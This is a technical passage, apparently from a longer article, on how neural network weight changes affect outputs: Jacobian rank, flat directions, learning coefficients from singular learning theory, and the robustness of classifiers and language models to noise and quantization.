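Even with a fixed cutoff, the count for the same weights can depend on the set of inputs. Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2024), in *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, compared the rank of J on images and on random noise. They trained their main network, which had 25,720 weights and three hidden layers of 30 ReLU units each, on 6,000 MNIST digits. After subtracting one rescaling for each of the 90 hidden units, the highest possible rank is 25,630.

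On 20,000 inputs of Gaussian noise, the rank usually reached that maximum or came very close. In one training run, it fell from 25,630 to 24,769. The rank was lower on the training and test images, and it fell during training. The number of outputs can't explain the lower rank, because each image gives ten probabilities that sum to one, so 6,000 images have 54,000 independent outputs, more than twice the number of weights. When Bona-Pellissier and colleagues trained networks on images with added noise, the rank on the training images rose close to the maximum at the highest noise level.

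They also proved a theorem that helps explain the contrast. If random inputs can fall anywhere in the input space, then with enough of them J almost surely reaches the highest rank that any set of inputs could give with the same weights. Digits occupy only a small part of that space, so they may never switch the ReLU units on and off in all the ways that noise does. Adding more digits may not raise the rank. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* shows that for most weights, once a sample has enough well-spread points from one linear piece of the function, more points from that piece don't raise the rank. For images of 784 pixels, 785 such points are enough.

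In networks with up to about 21,000 weights, the rank was nearly the same on the 6,000 training images as on 20,000 test images, which suggests that more digits would not have raised it. In larger networks, the rank was lower on the training images than on the test images. Part of that gap is unavoidable. The training images give only 54,000 independent outputs, so the rank on them could not reach 82,205, the number of weights in the largest network, whatever the network had learned.

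The measured ranks depend on a cutoff below which software treats singular values as zero, which is needed because rounding turns exact zeros into small numbers. The outputs here are also probabilities, so some of the fall in rank during training may reflect the network's growing confidence on the digits rather than directions that have stopped affecting the scores.

### The experiment of Belrose and Scherlis

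Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent Through the Training Jacobian*, measured how weights affect outputs and how training affects weights. Their network had 4,810 weights and one hidden layer of 64 units. They trained it to classify 8 × 8 pixel images of handwritten digits for 25 passes through the data, until the training loss was close to zero.

Shifting the starting weights slightly and training again on the same data also shifts the final weights. The training Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the final weights with respect to the starting weights. It has 4,810 rows and 4,810 columns, and is a different matrix from J.

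About 3,000 of the training Jacobian's singular values were extremely close to 1. For these directions, which Belrose and Scherlis call the bulk, the shift at the end of training also pointed almost exactly the same way as the shift at the start, so training passed it on nearly unchanged. Roughly 500 singular values were larger than the bulk's, some by orders of magnitude, so training magnified those shifts. About 750 were below 1, where training partly canceled the shift. These groups had no sharp boundary between them, so the researchers repeated their comparisons with many different cutoffs.

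When Belrose and Scherlis shifted the starting weights by up to 1,000 along a bulk direction, the final weights shifted by almost exactly the same amount. But along the direction with the largest singular value, the linear prediction failed at a shift between 0.1 and 1.

Next they moved the trained weights one unit along each direction and used KL divergence to measure how much the predictions changed. On ordinary test images of digits, bulk directions had almost no effect, while the other directions had a noticeable one. On images of white noise, in which every pixel is random, bulk directions had about as much effect as the rest. They also had far more effect on test images with inverted brightness than on the ordinary ones.

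The inputs also largely determined which directions belonged to the bulk. The bulk was similar across networks with different random starting weights, and between networks trained with correct labels and those trained with shuffled labels. But when Belrose and Scherlis trained on white noise instead of digits, very few singular values were close to 1.

They then computed J itself for a randomly initialized network, with the logarithms of the predicted probabilities as outputs. The singular values dropped sharply before the last 597 on the test images, but only before the last 65 on white noise. The near-flat directions on test images overlapped strongly with the bulk, while those on white noise overlapped with it no more than a random set of directions would.

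The 65 flat directions probably come from softmax, whose output stays the same when the same number is added to all its inputs. This gives one flat direction for each of the 64 columns of the final matrix and one more for the final biases. The paper doesn't report this explanation, which is an inference from the network's architecture. It assumes that the hidden units aren't ReLUs, because rescaling their weights would add another 64 flat directions.

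The other 530 or so flat directions must depend on the digits. Blank pixels could account for most of them. If a pixel is zero in every image, the 64 weights that connect it to the hidden units can change by any amount without affecting the output, so each blank pixel gives 64 flat directions. Eight such pixels would give 512, and adding the 65 from softmax would make 577, close to 597. This too is an inference, but it fits the other results, because the same weights do matter when white noise gives the pixel a random brightness or inversion gives it full brightness.

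### Why 600 and 3,000 can both be right

The 597 near-flat directions are about 12% of the network's 4,810, not most of them, while the 3,000 bulk directions are about 62%. Different tests identified the two groups, though both seem not to matter on digits.

Belrose and Scherlis use a simple model that makes the difference clear. Suppose the loss is exactly quadratic with a constant Hessian, and training follows the gradient continuously for a time t. A shift in the starting weights along a direction with eigenvalue λ then shrinks by the factor

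e^(−λt).

The factor is exactly 1 when λ is zero and close to 1 when λ is small compared with 1/t. For example, if J has a singular value of 0.01 along some direction, then under squared error with an exact fit, λ is 0.01² = 0.0001. If t is 100, the factor is e^(−0.01), or about 0.99. Training barely changes the weights along this direction, so the direction would count as nearly part of the bulk, even though its singular value in J is not zero.

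The length of training therefore sets the cutoff for the bulk. The 597 directions are those along which J is sharply smaller. The bulk can also include directions that affect the outputs too weakly for training to move the weights along them. If the bulk contains nearly all of the 597, about 2,400 of its directions have this weak effect.

The two matrices also differ in timing. Belrose and Scherlis computed J before training, while the training Jacobian reflects the whole run, during which J changes. Once the network fits the training images confidently, the loss becomes flat even along directions that still change the scores, so training stops correcting shifts along them.

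Neither count is enough to tell how robust the network is, because random noise also moves the weights along the roughly 1,800 directions outside the bulk, which do affect predictions on digits. The experiment is also small. Belrose and Scherlis repeated part of it on LeNet-5, an image classifier with 61,706 weights, and again found most of the training Jacobian's singular values very close to 1. That matrix has 3.8 billion entries, and computing the singular values alone took hundreds of processor-days. The researchers did not have the directions in time to test whether moving along them changes the larger network's outputs.

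### Unchanged on which inputs?

A claim that a weight change leaves the network's function unchanged is incomplete without a specified set of inputs, such as the training examples or new examples of the same kind. The exception is a change based on a symmetry of the architecture, which leaves the outputs the same on every input.

One objection to the 2022 argument is that two networks can agree on every training example and still differ arbitrarily elsewhere, even on inputs very close to the training data. Three ReLU units are enough to show this. Suppose a network takes one number as input, its training inputs are 0 and 1, and we add

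t · [ReLU(x − 0.4) − 2ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(x − 0.6)]

to its output. The expression in brackets is zero at both 0 and 1, so changing t is an exactly flat direction on the training set. At x = 0.5 the expression equals 0.1, so the output there changes by 0.1t. By making t large enough, we can change that output as much as we like.

The set of weights that give the same training outputs includes networks that behave erratically on other inputs, so its dimension alone doesn't show that a trained network is robust in any useful sense. A better test compares outputs over the distribution of inputs the network is likely to receive, rather than over a fixed list.

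The objection has less force against claims about random noise. If someone picks a direction because it is flat on 100 examples, there is no reason to expect it to be flat on others, and the number of exactly flat directions usually falls as one adds inputs. But isotropic noise doesn't depend on the examples, so a random sample of inputs gives an unbiased estimate of its average squared effect over the whole distribution.

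Measurements on language models suggest that a fairly small sample of text can be enough to estimate the Hessian spectrum for text from the same source. Granziol and Juarev found that using 30 times as much of Pythia-160M's training data barely changed the model's spectrum. Meterez and colleagues saw no significant difference between spectra estimated from 10 million and 100 million tokens, even among the small eigenvalues. *WinQ* (2026) estimates such spectra from only 200,000 tokens. These comparisons don't cover text of a different kind.

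Even on the right distribution, an average can hide directions that matter for a few inputs. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) studied text that language models had memorized. A memorized passage can have its own steep directions in weight space, but these differ from passage to passage, so they look nearly flat when curvature is averaged over the data. Removing the parts of the weights that lay along directions of low average curvature made the models much worse at reciting memorized text but mostly preserved their general abilities. The paper estimated curvature with a method that treats layers separately, which Granziol and Juarev's tests suggest can be inaccurate. However accurate the estimate was, the effect of the removal shows that directions that looked unimportant on average still carried specific behavior.

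## When the weight change is not infinitesimal

Moving the weights along a first-order flat direction is certain to leave the outputs unchanged only if the step is infinitely small. Rounding, noise and further training all move the weights a finite distance, so the second derivatives of the outputs start to matter. The outputs may curve only slightly along each flat direction, but a large network has so many of these directions that the effects can add up.

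### How small curvatures add up

For a single output f, the next approximation after the linear one is

f(x; θ + δ) ≈ f(x; θ) + ∇f · δ + ½ δᵀ∇²f δ,

where ∇f is the output's gradient and ∇²f is the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the weights. Under isotropic noise, the linear term averages to zero because positive and negative changes are equally likely. The quadratic term averages

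½σ² tr(∇²f).

The trace adds up the output's curvature over all N perpendicular directions, including the first-order flat ones.

Suppose a network has ten active directions with singular value 1 and a million first-order flat directions. Noise of σ = 0.01 on every weight typically moves the whole list of outputs by 0.01 × √10 ≈ 0.03 through the active directions. If one output has a curvature of 0.001 along every flat direction, the noise also shifts that output by an average of ½ × 0.01² × 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 0.05 through the flat directions, which is more than the active directions move all the outputs combined. With σ = 0.001, the active directions contribute more, about 0.003 compared with 0.0005 from the flat ones, because first-order effects scale with σ and second-order effects with σ².

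The curvatures add up like this only if they have the same sign. If half of them are 0.001 and half are −0.001, the mean shift is zero. With Gaussian noise, the typical shift is roughly 0.00007, about 700 times smaller than before.

In an ordinary layered ReLU network, the curvatures cancel exactly. With all the other weights fixed, the output is a piecewise linear function of any single weight, so its second derivative with respect to that weight is zero wherever it exists. The trace is the sum of these second derivatives, so it is zero. Noise still has an average effect because it switches units on and off. If the noise changes a unit's incoming signal by an amount with standard deviation s, the unit's average output over many inputs rises by about ½ρs², where ρ is the density of its incoming signals near zero. If those signals follow a standard normal distribution and s = 0.1, the rise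 is about 0.002. In networks with smooth units such as GELU, the curvatures need not cancel.

In *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026) measured how large a weight change must be before the second-order effect on the loss, which comes from curvature, exceeds the first-order effect. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion weights. They added a random change to the weights, then subtracted the same change from the original weights, and recorded the loss each time. Half the difference between the two losses is mostly the first-order effect, and their average minus the original loss is mostly the second-order effect.

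The first-order part dominated when the noise on each weight was around 0.0001. Above that, curvature dominated and random changes increased the loss. Noise of 0.0001 on each of half a billion weights has a total length of only about 2.2. The limit depended on the task. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, curvature dominated at every noise scale tested.

### Which flat directions stay flat

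Whether a direction stays flat over a finite distance depends on why it is flat. If a change D to a weight matrix sends every activation vector h from the chosen inputs to zero, the outputs on those inputs stay the same however large D is. Several layers can change this way at once, because each change leaves the next layer's activations unchanged.

Directions that are flat because of the backward gradient g are less likely to stay flat under a finite change. They satisfy gᵀDh = 0, but moving along them changes the signals. Since g generally depends on the signals, it changes too, and gᵀDh may no longer be zero. For example, suppose the output is p₁ + p₂², where p₂ = wx and w is zero. The backward gradient is then (1, 0) on every input, so changing w has no first-order effect on the output. But changing w to t adds t²x² to the output.

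In a ReLU network, the backward gradient stays constant until some later unit switches on or off, so a direction of this kind can be exactly flat for some distance. For example, suppose a network adds the unit ReLU(wx − 1) to its output, where w starts at 0 and every input x lies between 0 and 1. The unit is off on every input, and raising w has no effect until w passes 1. Beyond that, the unit adds w − 1 to the output at x = 1.

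Synchronized ReLU units, which fire on the same inputs, have a similar limit. With all four weights equal to 1, the earlier network a₁ReLU(w₁x) + a₂ReLU(w₂x) outputs 2x for positive x and zero for negative x. Raising w₁ by t and lowering w₂ by t leaves these outputs unchanged as long as t is at most 1. At t = 1.5, w₂ is −0.5, so the second unit fires on negative inputs instead of positive ones. The output is then 2.5 instead of 2 at x = 1, and 0.5 instead of 0 at x = −1.

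Even a symmetry of the architecture usually keeps the outputs unchanged only along a curved path. Rescaling the network w₂w₁x moves its weights along the curve w₁w₂ = 1. A straight step from (1, 1) to (1 + t, 1 − t) leaves that curve, which is why it changed the output in the earlier example. Random noise doesn't follow the curve either, so it has a second-order effect even along directions that come from symmetries.

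### When equivalent weights form a smooth surface

If J has the same rank r at all weight settings near the trained weights, then the nearby weights that give the same outputs as the trained weights form a smooth surface with N − r dimensions. This follows from the constant-rank theorem, a standard result in calculus. The first-order flat directions are exactly the directions tangent to this surface at the trained weights, so each one is the start of a curved path along which the outputs stay the same.

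The easiest case is a network with k outputs on the chosen inputs, more than k weights, and a J of full rank k. J then has k linearly independent columns, which stay independent for all nearby weights because the derivatives change continuously. Adjusting the k weights for those columns can therefore restore the outputs after any small change to the other N − k weights. The nearby weight settings that leave the outputs unchanged form a surface of N − k dimensions.

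If the rank is lower than k, continuity guarantees only that it won't fall further at nearby weights. It may rise, and then the theorem doesn't apply. Two small examples show what can go wrong.

Suppose a model has one weight w and output f = w³. The derivative 3w² is zero at w = 0, so the weight direction is flat to first order there and N − r = 1. But only w = 0 gives an output of zero, so the set of equivalent weights is a single point rather than a one-dimensional surface.

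The output f = w₁w₂ is zero exactly when at least one of the weights is zero, so the weights that give zero output form a cross made of the two axes. This cross is one-dimensional, even though f has two first-order flat directions when both weights are zero, which would suggest a two-dimensional surface.

For networks built from smooth analytic functions (those that equal a convergent power series near every point), the weight settings with less than the maximum rank have zero volume in weight space. Training can still lead to them. If the target for f = w₁w₂ is zero and training includes weight decay, the loss is lowest where both weights are zero, at the center of the cross. The theorem also gives no distances, so a surface of equivalent weights may bend so sharply that a straight step leaves it almost immediately.

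### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory provides a measure of degeneracy at such exceptional points. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed this branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which different weights can give the same function. The measure is based on how fast the volume of low-loss weights shrinks as the loss threshold falls, rather than on a count of dimensions.

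Let V(ε) be the volume of the weights near a minimum whose loss is less than ε above the minimum. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapt Watanabe's result to a single minimum. As ε approaches zero,

V(ε) ≈ C ε^q (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where C is a constant. The exponent q is the learning coefficient. (Papers usually write it as λ, the letter used above for eigenvalues.) The whole number m is the multiplicity. When m is 1, halving ε divides the volume by 2^q, so a lower coefficient means that the low-loss region shrinks more slowly.

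For an ordinary quadratic minimum in N weights, the quadratic volume estimate gives q = N/2. In the interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, the mathematician Daniel Murfet gives the example of a loss that depends on ten weights but is a sum of only eight squares. Two weights are free, so the coefficient is 8/2 = 4. For losses that aren't sums of squares, the Hessian's rank doesn't determine the coefficient. In the following examples, the loss is the squared output and all weights are zero.

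| Output | Loss | Weights with the same output | Hessian rank | Learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | w² | A point | 1 | 1/2 |
| w³ | w⁶ | A point | 0 | 1/6 |
| w₁, with w₂ unused | w₁² | A line | 1 | 1/2 |
| w₁w₂ | w₁²w₂² | A cross | 0 | 1/2 |
| w₁w₂² | w₁²w₂⁴ | A cross | 0 | 1/4 |

The output w₁w₂ has the same coefficient as w₁ alone, even though its Hessian has lower rank. Moving both weights at once raises the loss, so the second flat direction doesn't add another free dimension. The crossing of the two flat directions does add some low-loss volume, which is why the multiplicity m is 2 for w₁w₂ and 1 for w₁. With both weights between −1 and 1 and ε = 0.0001, the low-loss region has an area of 0.22 for w₁w₂ and 0.04 for w₁.

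Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, prove that the Hessian's rank r at a local minimum is at most twice the learning coefficient. Their proof changes coordinates to split the loss into r squares and a remainder that depends only on the other coordinates and has no quadratic part. The squares contribute r/2 to the coefficient, and the remainder can't reduce it. If the remainder is constant, the coefficient is exactly r/2. The theorem assumes the loss is analytic, which excludes the points where ReLU units switch.

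The coefficient also has an upper limit. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, states that the coefficient is below N/2 whenever the set of best weights has at least one dimension. If that set is a smooth surface of N − r dimensions, the coefficient is at most r/2, because the loss rises no faster than quadratically as the weights move away from the surface. Where the constant-rank theorem applies and the behavioral loss is analytic, the upper and lower limits are equal, so the coefficient is exactly half the rank of J.

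*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) works out such a case for networks with quadratic units. With ten inputs and two hidden units, the function can change in 22 independent ways near a typical solution, and the local learning coefficient is half that number, 11. At less regular points, the coefficient depends on more than the rank of the Fisher matrix. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives an upper bound from six quantities, including that rank.

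The learning coefficient corrects the count of flat directions, but it doesn't measure robustness to noise. Lau and colleagues prove that the coefficient stays the same under smooth, invertible changes of coordinates. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) of the network w₂w₁x therefore have the same coefficient, although the second is far more sensitive to equal noise on each weight. The coefficient also leaves out the constant C, which depends on the sizes of the singular values. In the earlier comparison, network A has ten singular values of 1 and network B has ten of 10. Both have a coefficient of 5, but the same noise moves B's outputs ten times as far.

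### Effective parameters at a chosen loss

The definition takes ε to zero, so any curvature counts in full, however slight. Consider a network with one weight and two outputs, cw and w², where c is small. At w = 0, the summed squared change in its outputs is

L = c²w² + w⁴.

The two terms are equal at w = c, where each is c⁴. When ε is much larger than c⁴, the quartic term dominates and the region extends to about ε^(1/4) on each side of zero, so V ≈ 2ε^(1/4) and the exponent is 1/4. When ε is much smaller than c⁴, the quadratic term dominates, so V ≈ 2√ε/c and the exponent is 1/2. When ε = 2c⁴, the region ends at w = c on the positive side, and the exponent is 1/3.

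Bushnaq and colleagues use this loss as an illustration, but their paper gives the crossover as c^(1/4) and the volume below it as 2√ε/c². Both formulas appear to be wrong. With c = 0.1, the printed formula puts the crossover at a loss of about 0.56 instead of 0.0001. But at ε = 0.01, below that printed crossover, the exponent is already 0.26, close to the quartic value.

They propose measuring the exponent at a chosen loss scale ε instead of taking the limit:

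q(ε) = ε · d(log V)/dε.

The effective parameter count is twice this value for the behavioral loss. In the example, it rises from half a parameter to one as ε falls. They stop at a finite ε because training doesn't run forever. A trained network implements some procedure plus small irregularities, and taking ε to zero would count every irregularity as a parameter. They don't fix a value of ε, but suggest that it depend on the question. For someone comparing networks trained from different random starts, the natural scale might be the variation between those networks.

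For a quadratic loss, the count has a simple form. With a Gaussian prior of standard deviation s on each weight and a gradual threshold, the volume formula from the earlier discussion of low-loss regions gives

effective parameters = Σᵢ λᵢ / (λᵢ + ε/s²),

where the λᵢ are the Hessian's eigenvalues. Muta and Imaizumi discuss a sum of this form, which goes back to David MacKay, and note that it never exceeds the Hessian's rank. A direction counts as nearly 1 if its eigenvalue is much larger than ε/s², and as nearly 0 if it is much smaller.

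The table shows the formula's results for networks A, B and C, where C has a thousand singular values of 0.1. The prior has s = 1, and the loss is half the summed squared output change.

| Loss scale ε | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| 0.01 | 9.9 | 10 | 500 |
| 0.0001 | 10 | 10 | 990 |

C has as many effective parameters as B at the coarsest scale and 99 times as many at the finest. Isotropic noise still has the same average first-order effect on C as on A, because their traces are equal.

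### Estimating the coefficient in large networks

Nobody can compute V(ε) directly in a space of a billion dimensions, so Lau and colleagues sample weights near the trained ones, with probability proportional to e^(−rise/T), where the rise is the increase in the loss and T is a small number. On average, the loss rises by T/2 in a quadratic direction and by T/4 in a direction where the loss is w⁴. In general the average rise is about qT for small T, so dividing it by T gives an estimate of the learning coefficient. With n training examples, they set T to (log n)/n, which is about 0.000014 for a million examples.

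Each sampling step resembles an ordinary training step and takes about as much compute. It moves the weights down the gradient of the loss on a small batch of data, pulls them back toward their trained values and adds Gaussian noise.

The estimate depends on the strength γ of the pull toward the trained weights, which multiplies the sampling probability by e^(−γd²/2) at distance d. For a quadratic loss, a direction with eigenvalue λᵢ then contributes ½λᵢ/(λᵢ + γT) to the estimate. This is half of its term in the effective parameter count, with ε = T and s² = 1/γ. The estimate therefore describes the network at a finite scale set by γ and T, and directions with eigenvalues far below γT add almost nothing to it.

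Mathematicians have worked out the true coefficients of deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices with no nonlinear units in between, so researchers can use these networks to check the method. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) found that estimates matched the known values in networks with up to 100 million weights.

Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, built a harder test with known values at both more and less degenerate points, and used it to compare five sampling methods. In networks with 10 million weights, every method was accurate on average for some step size. But many of the standard method's sampling runs failed at the step sizes where its average was accurate. Methods that adapt the step to each weight worked over a wider range of step sizes and were better at ranking networks by their true coefficients.

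The standard sampling method gave values that were too low at the more degenerate points but accurate at the less degenerate ones. The adaptive methods gave values that were too high at the less degenerate points. A difference between two estimates can therefore come partly from the sampling method.

No theorem explains why the sampling works as well as it does. Existing proofs require that the gradient not grow too quickly far from the minimum, but the loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, which breaks that requirement when N is above 1. Hitchcock and Hoogland call the success of local sampling an open theoretical problem.

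For language models, there are no known true values to compare the estimates with. Murfet told Filan that the absolute estimates are most likely wrong, but that he trusted changes in the estimate during training more. Estimates can also fail for small parts of a network. When *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) restricted the sampling to one dead unit in a small network, the estimate was negative, which is impossible for a true learning coefficient, and no calibration setting fixed it.

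Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) checked the estimates indirectly in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. They compressed Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights until the loss rose by a set amount. Models with higher estimated coefficients tended to tolerate less compression. When they compressed the models by rounding the weights to fewer bits, this relationship was linear over much of training. The result supports using the estimates to compare models or stages of training, but it can't show that a particular value is correct.

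### How long local structure survives further training

Further training can move the weights far enough that a different set of directions matters. To test this, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko trained a transformer with about 500,000 weights on four tasks with sequences of digits, such as copying and sorting. They then trained it on only one of the tasks for another 10,000 steps, which made it worse at the others. Finally, they trained it on the original mixture again for up to 100 steps so that it would relearn what it had forgotten.

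At the start, the gradients of each task's loss on different batches lay mostly in a subspace of two to eight dimensions. The subspaces of different tasks overlapped only slightly, by 0.11 on average on a scale where 1 means identical. To first order, training on one task should barely affect another. But this small initial overlap did not protect the other tasks over a long run. After the 10,000 steps, accuracy on the worst-affected one had fallen by 56 to 95 percentage points.

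The subspace also moved. After 100 steps of relearning, its overlap with the original had fallen from 1 to between 0.12 and 0.17, still far more than chance, since random subspaces in such a large network barely overlap. Ordinary relearning reached 30% accuracy, but it reached only 10% when Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko confined each step to the subspace they had measured before relearning began.

A repeat of the experiment on two small language models, DistilGPT-2 and GPT-2, used LoRA, which trains a small set of added low-rank matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The subspace measured before relearning contained about 15% of the total weight change that relearning produced, while the subspace spanned by the first ten relearning steps contained about 77%. The comparison favors the ten steps because they are part of the total change. They also can't be found without starting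 to relearn.

In the same models, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko also tried confining training to the subspace measured before relearning. Accuracy rose by 5.2 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for unrestricted training. They draw no geometric conclusion from this test because they consider confined training too artificial. Still, the result suggests that a subspace can miss most of the path that unrestricted training takes and yet contain another path that works nearly as well.

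The gradient subspace can move even if J stays the same. If the loss is quadratic with a constant Hessian H, a gradient-descent step of size η turns the gradient v into v − ηHv. This generally points in a new direction, because training removes the error along steep directions first. Some of the measured drift may therefore come from changes in the errors rather than in how the outputs respond to the weights.

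The drift matters most to someone who relies on particular flat directions, for example by restricting later training to directions that didn't affect an earlier task. They would have to remeasure those directions as training proceeds. But if the active directions rotate and the singular values stay the same, the average first-order effect of isotropic noise doesn't change.

It is less clear that the gradients of large language models lie in such small subspaces at all. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko used only a few dozen batches for each model, so the gradients couldn't span more than a few dozen dimensions, whatever the model had learned. They therefore repeated the measurement with random vectors of the same lengths in place of the gradients. The real gradients had a clearly lower effective rank than the random vectors in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, but almost the same effective rank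 in a 7-billion-parameter one.

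## Random and targeted weight changes in trained networks

If a few steep directions account for most of a network's response, a random weight change should usually do little, while a targeted change of the same length can do great damage. In 2020, Raghavan and colleagues found both effects in image classifiers. Experiments on language models, however, show that random changes that barely affect average accuracy can still alter many individual answers.

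### Small changes to image classifiers

Raghavan and colleagues tested VGG-11, a convolutional network that correctly classified 91% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. After random weight changes of length 1, accuracy stayed between 88% and 91%. A change of length at most 1 along steep directions of JᵀJ lowered accuracy to 13%, barely better than guessing, and the network then labeled most images as automobiles.

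The small digit classifier from earlier sections was less fragile. Changes in 1,000 random directions lowered its accuracy from 98% to 97.2–97.6%, while a targeted change lowered it to 70%.

In VGG-11, fewer than one direction in 10,000 counted as vulnerable under the paper's cutoff. If the other directions had no effect, the earlier formula for low-rank networks would imply that the worst change moves the outputs at least 100 times as far as a typical random one. The paper reports an average change per weight of less than one millionth. This appears to be a mistake, because even in a network with 100 million weights, a random change of length 1 moves a typical weight by about 0.0001.

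The classifiers also tolerated much larger damage. A digit classifier with one hidden layer of 400 units lost only about 10% of its performance when 80% of those units stopped working. VGG-11 could lose about 60% of the units in any one layer without performing worse. Performance collapsed when the damage exceeded these levels.

A small change along a steep direction can alter many weights, not just a few. To first order, moving a single weight by t changes the outputs by t times the length of that weight's column in J. This length can't exceed J's largest singular value, so a small change to one weight never changes the outputs more than the worst change of the same size.

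But a memory error can multiply a weight by thousands, and the linear approximation is of little use for a change that large. Raghavan and colleagues mention radiation and deliberate attacks as causes of such errors. They tested only image classifiers, so their results don't show how few altered weights would disable a language model.

### Rounding weights to save memory

Many people who run language models save memory by quantization, which changes the weights by storing each one with fewer bits. In the simplest version, software rounds each weight to the nearest of 2ᵇ evenly spaced values, where b is the number of bits per weight. If the spacing is Δ, the rounding error lies between −Δ/2 and Δ/2, and its typical (root-mean-square) size is Δ/√12, or about 0.29Δ.

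Suppose all the weights lie between −0.1 and 0.1.

| Bits per weight | Spacing | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.00078 | 0.00023 |
| 4 | 0.013 | 0.0038 |

Rounding weights to 4 bits instead of 8 makes the typical error 17 times as large. If the errors behave like independent noise, the average squared output change grows by a factor of 289, to first order. A network that tolerates 8-bit rounding may therefore fail at 4 bits, even though its rank and singular values are the same in both cases.

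One unusually large weight can make rounding worse for all the others. If the evenly spaced values must extend to 1 instead of 0.1 to include a single weight, the spacing becomes ten times as wide and the typical error on every other weight becomes ten times as large. Giving separate groups of weights their own spacing limits this increase to the group that contains the large weight.

Rounding is an imperfect test of robustness to random noise. Software can round each weight up or down based on the effect on the outputs, so that the errors partly cancel. A model may then work well after coarse rounding even if random noise of the same size would damage it.

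### Why a decision can survive a change in scores

A classifier chooses the answer with the highest score, so its choice stays the same as long as no rival overtakes the leader. Let m be the margin between the leader and its nearest rival, and let g be the gradient of that margin with respect to the weights. A small weight change δ changes the margin by about g · δ. Under Gaussian noise of size σ on every weight, this change has a standard deviation of σ‖g‖, so the probability that the rival overtakes the leader is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below

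−m / (σ‖g‖).

For example, if a network has a million weights, a margin of 3 and a gradient of length 100, noise of 0.01 on every weight typically changes the margin by about 1. The rival class then ends up with the higher score in about 0.1% of cases. Noise of 0.03 raises this to 16%.

The random change with noise of 0.01 has a total length of about 10. A change directly opposite to g needs a length of only 3/100 = 0.03 to close the margin. A decision that random noise is very unlikely to flip can therefore be flipped by a targeted change more than 300 times shorter.

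The gradient g is the difference between two rows of J, one for each score. If a weight change raises both scores equally, the margin and the decision stay the same. By the formula above, a margin protects a decision only if it is large compared with σ‖g‖, so scaling up all the scores doesn't help.

### The margin-to-spread ratio

A language model has tens of thousands of rival tokens at each position, so it has tens of thousands of margins. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, summarize them in one number, the margin-to-spread ratio:

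ρ = h / κ,

where h is the correct token's score minus the average score of the wrong tokens, and κ is the standard deviation of the wrong tokens' scores. (In this subsection, ρ means this ratio and not the length of a weight change.)

| Correct score | Wrong scores | h | κ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1, 0, −1 | 8 | 0.82 | 9.8 |
| 8 | 4, 0, −4 | 8 | 3.3 | 2.4 |

The average margin is 8 in both rows, but the closest competing score is 7 points behind in the first row and only 4 in the second. Doubling every score leaves the ratio unchanged, so greater confidence alone doesn't raise it.

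Li and colleagues connect the ratio to weight noise in a simple model with a single weight matrix W. The model receives a vector u and gives candidate j the score vⱼᵀWu, where vⱼ is a fixed vector for that candidate. Pick a wrong candidate at random and add noise of size σ to every entry of W. The gap between the correct score and the wrong one still averages h. Its variance is κ², from the choice of candidate, plus σ²G², from the noise, where G² is the average squared length of the gap's gradient. Cantelli's inequality, a standard result in probability, then guarantees that the expected share of wrong candidates that stay below the correct one is at least

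h² / (h² + κ² + σ²G²).

At a fixed noise level relative to κ, a higher ratio gives a better guarantee, but the guarantee is weak for large vocabularies. If h is 5 and both κ and σG are 1, at least 93% of the wrong candidates stay below the correct one. With 50,000 wrong candidates, up to about 3,700 could still overtake it, and one is enough to change the decision. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds are informative about the top choice only when ρ² is much larger than the number of candidates.

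The evidence that the ratio matters in language models is therefore experimental. Li and colleagues measured the ratio in 72 checkpoints (saved copies) of models with 30 million to 600 million weights, taking the median over tokens that the model predicted correctly. They added Gaussian noise to each weight matrix, scaled to a chosen fraction of the matrix's norm, and found the fraction at which the loss on new text rose by 0.05 or 0.1. A rise of 0.05 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens falls by about 5%.

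The ratio and the tolerated noise had a Spearman correlation of 0.83 at both thresholds, so checkpoints with higher ratios usually tolerated more noise. Spearman correlation compares only rankings, with 1 meaning that the checkpoints are in the same order on both quantities. It doesn't measure how much noise a checkpoint with a given ratio can tolerate.

It also doesn't show that raising the ratio would make a model more robust. The ratio uses only the unchanged model's scores, not gradients, so it can predict tolerance only if the spread of the wrong scores happens to vary with the model's sensitivity to its weights. The checkpoints also differed in size and amount of training data, which may affect both the ratio and the tolerance.

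Half of the comparison used models trained with AdamW, a common algorithm that adjusts the step size for each weight. The other half used models trained with Muon, a newer algorithm whose update to a weight matrix has the same size along all its singular directions. The correlation was higher within each group, at 0.87 to 0.89 for AdamW and 0.92 to 0.93 for Muon.

The overall figure may be lower partly because the ratio doesn't always rank the two algorithms correctly. With little training data, Muon's models had higher ratios than AdamW's. But when Li and colleagues added noise equal to 2% of each matrix's norm, the loss of Muon's models rose more at every amount of training data they tested. The difference grew with more data, even though Muon's models had a lower loss before the noise.

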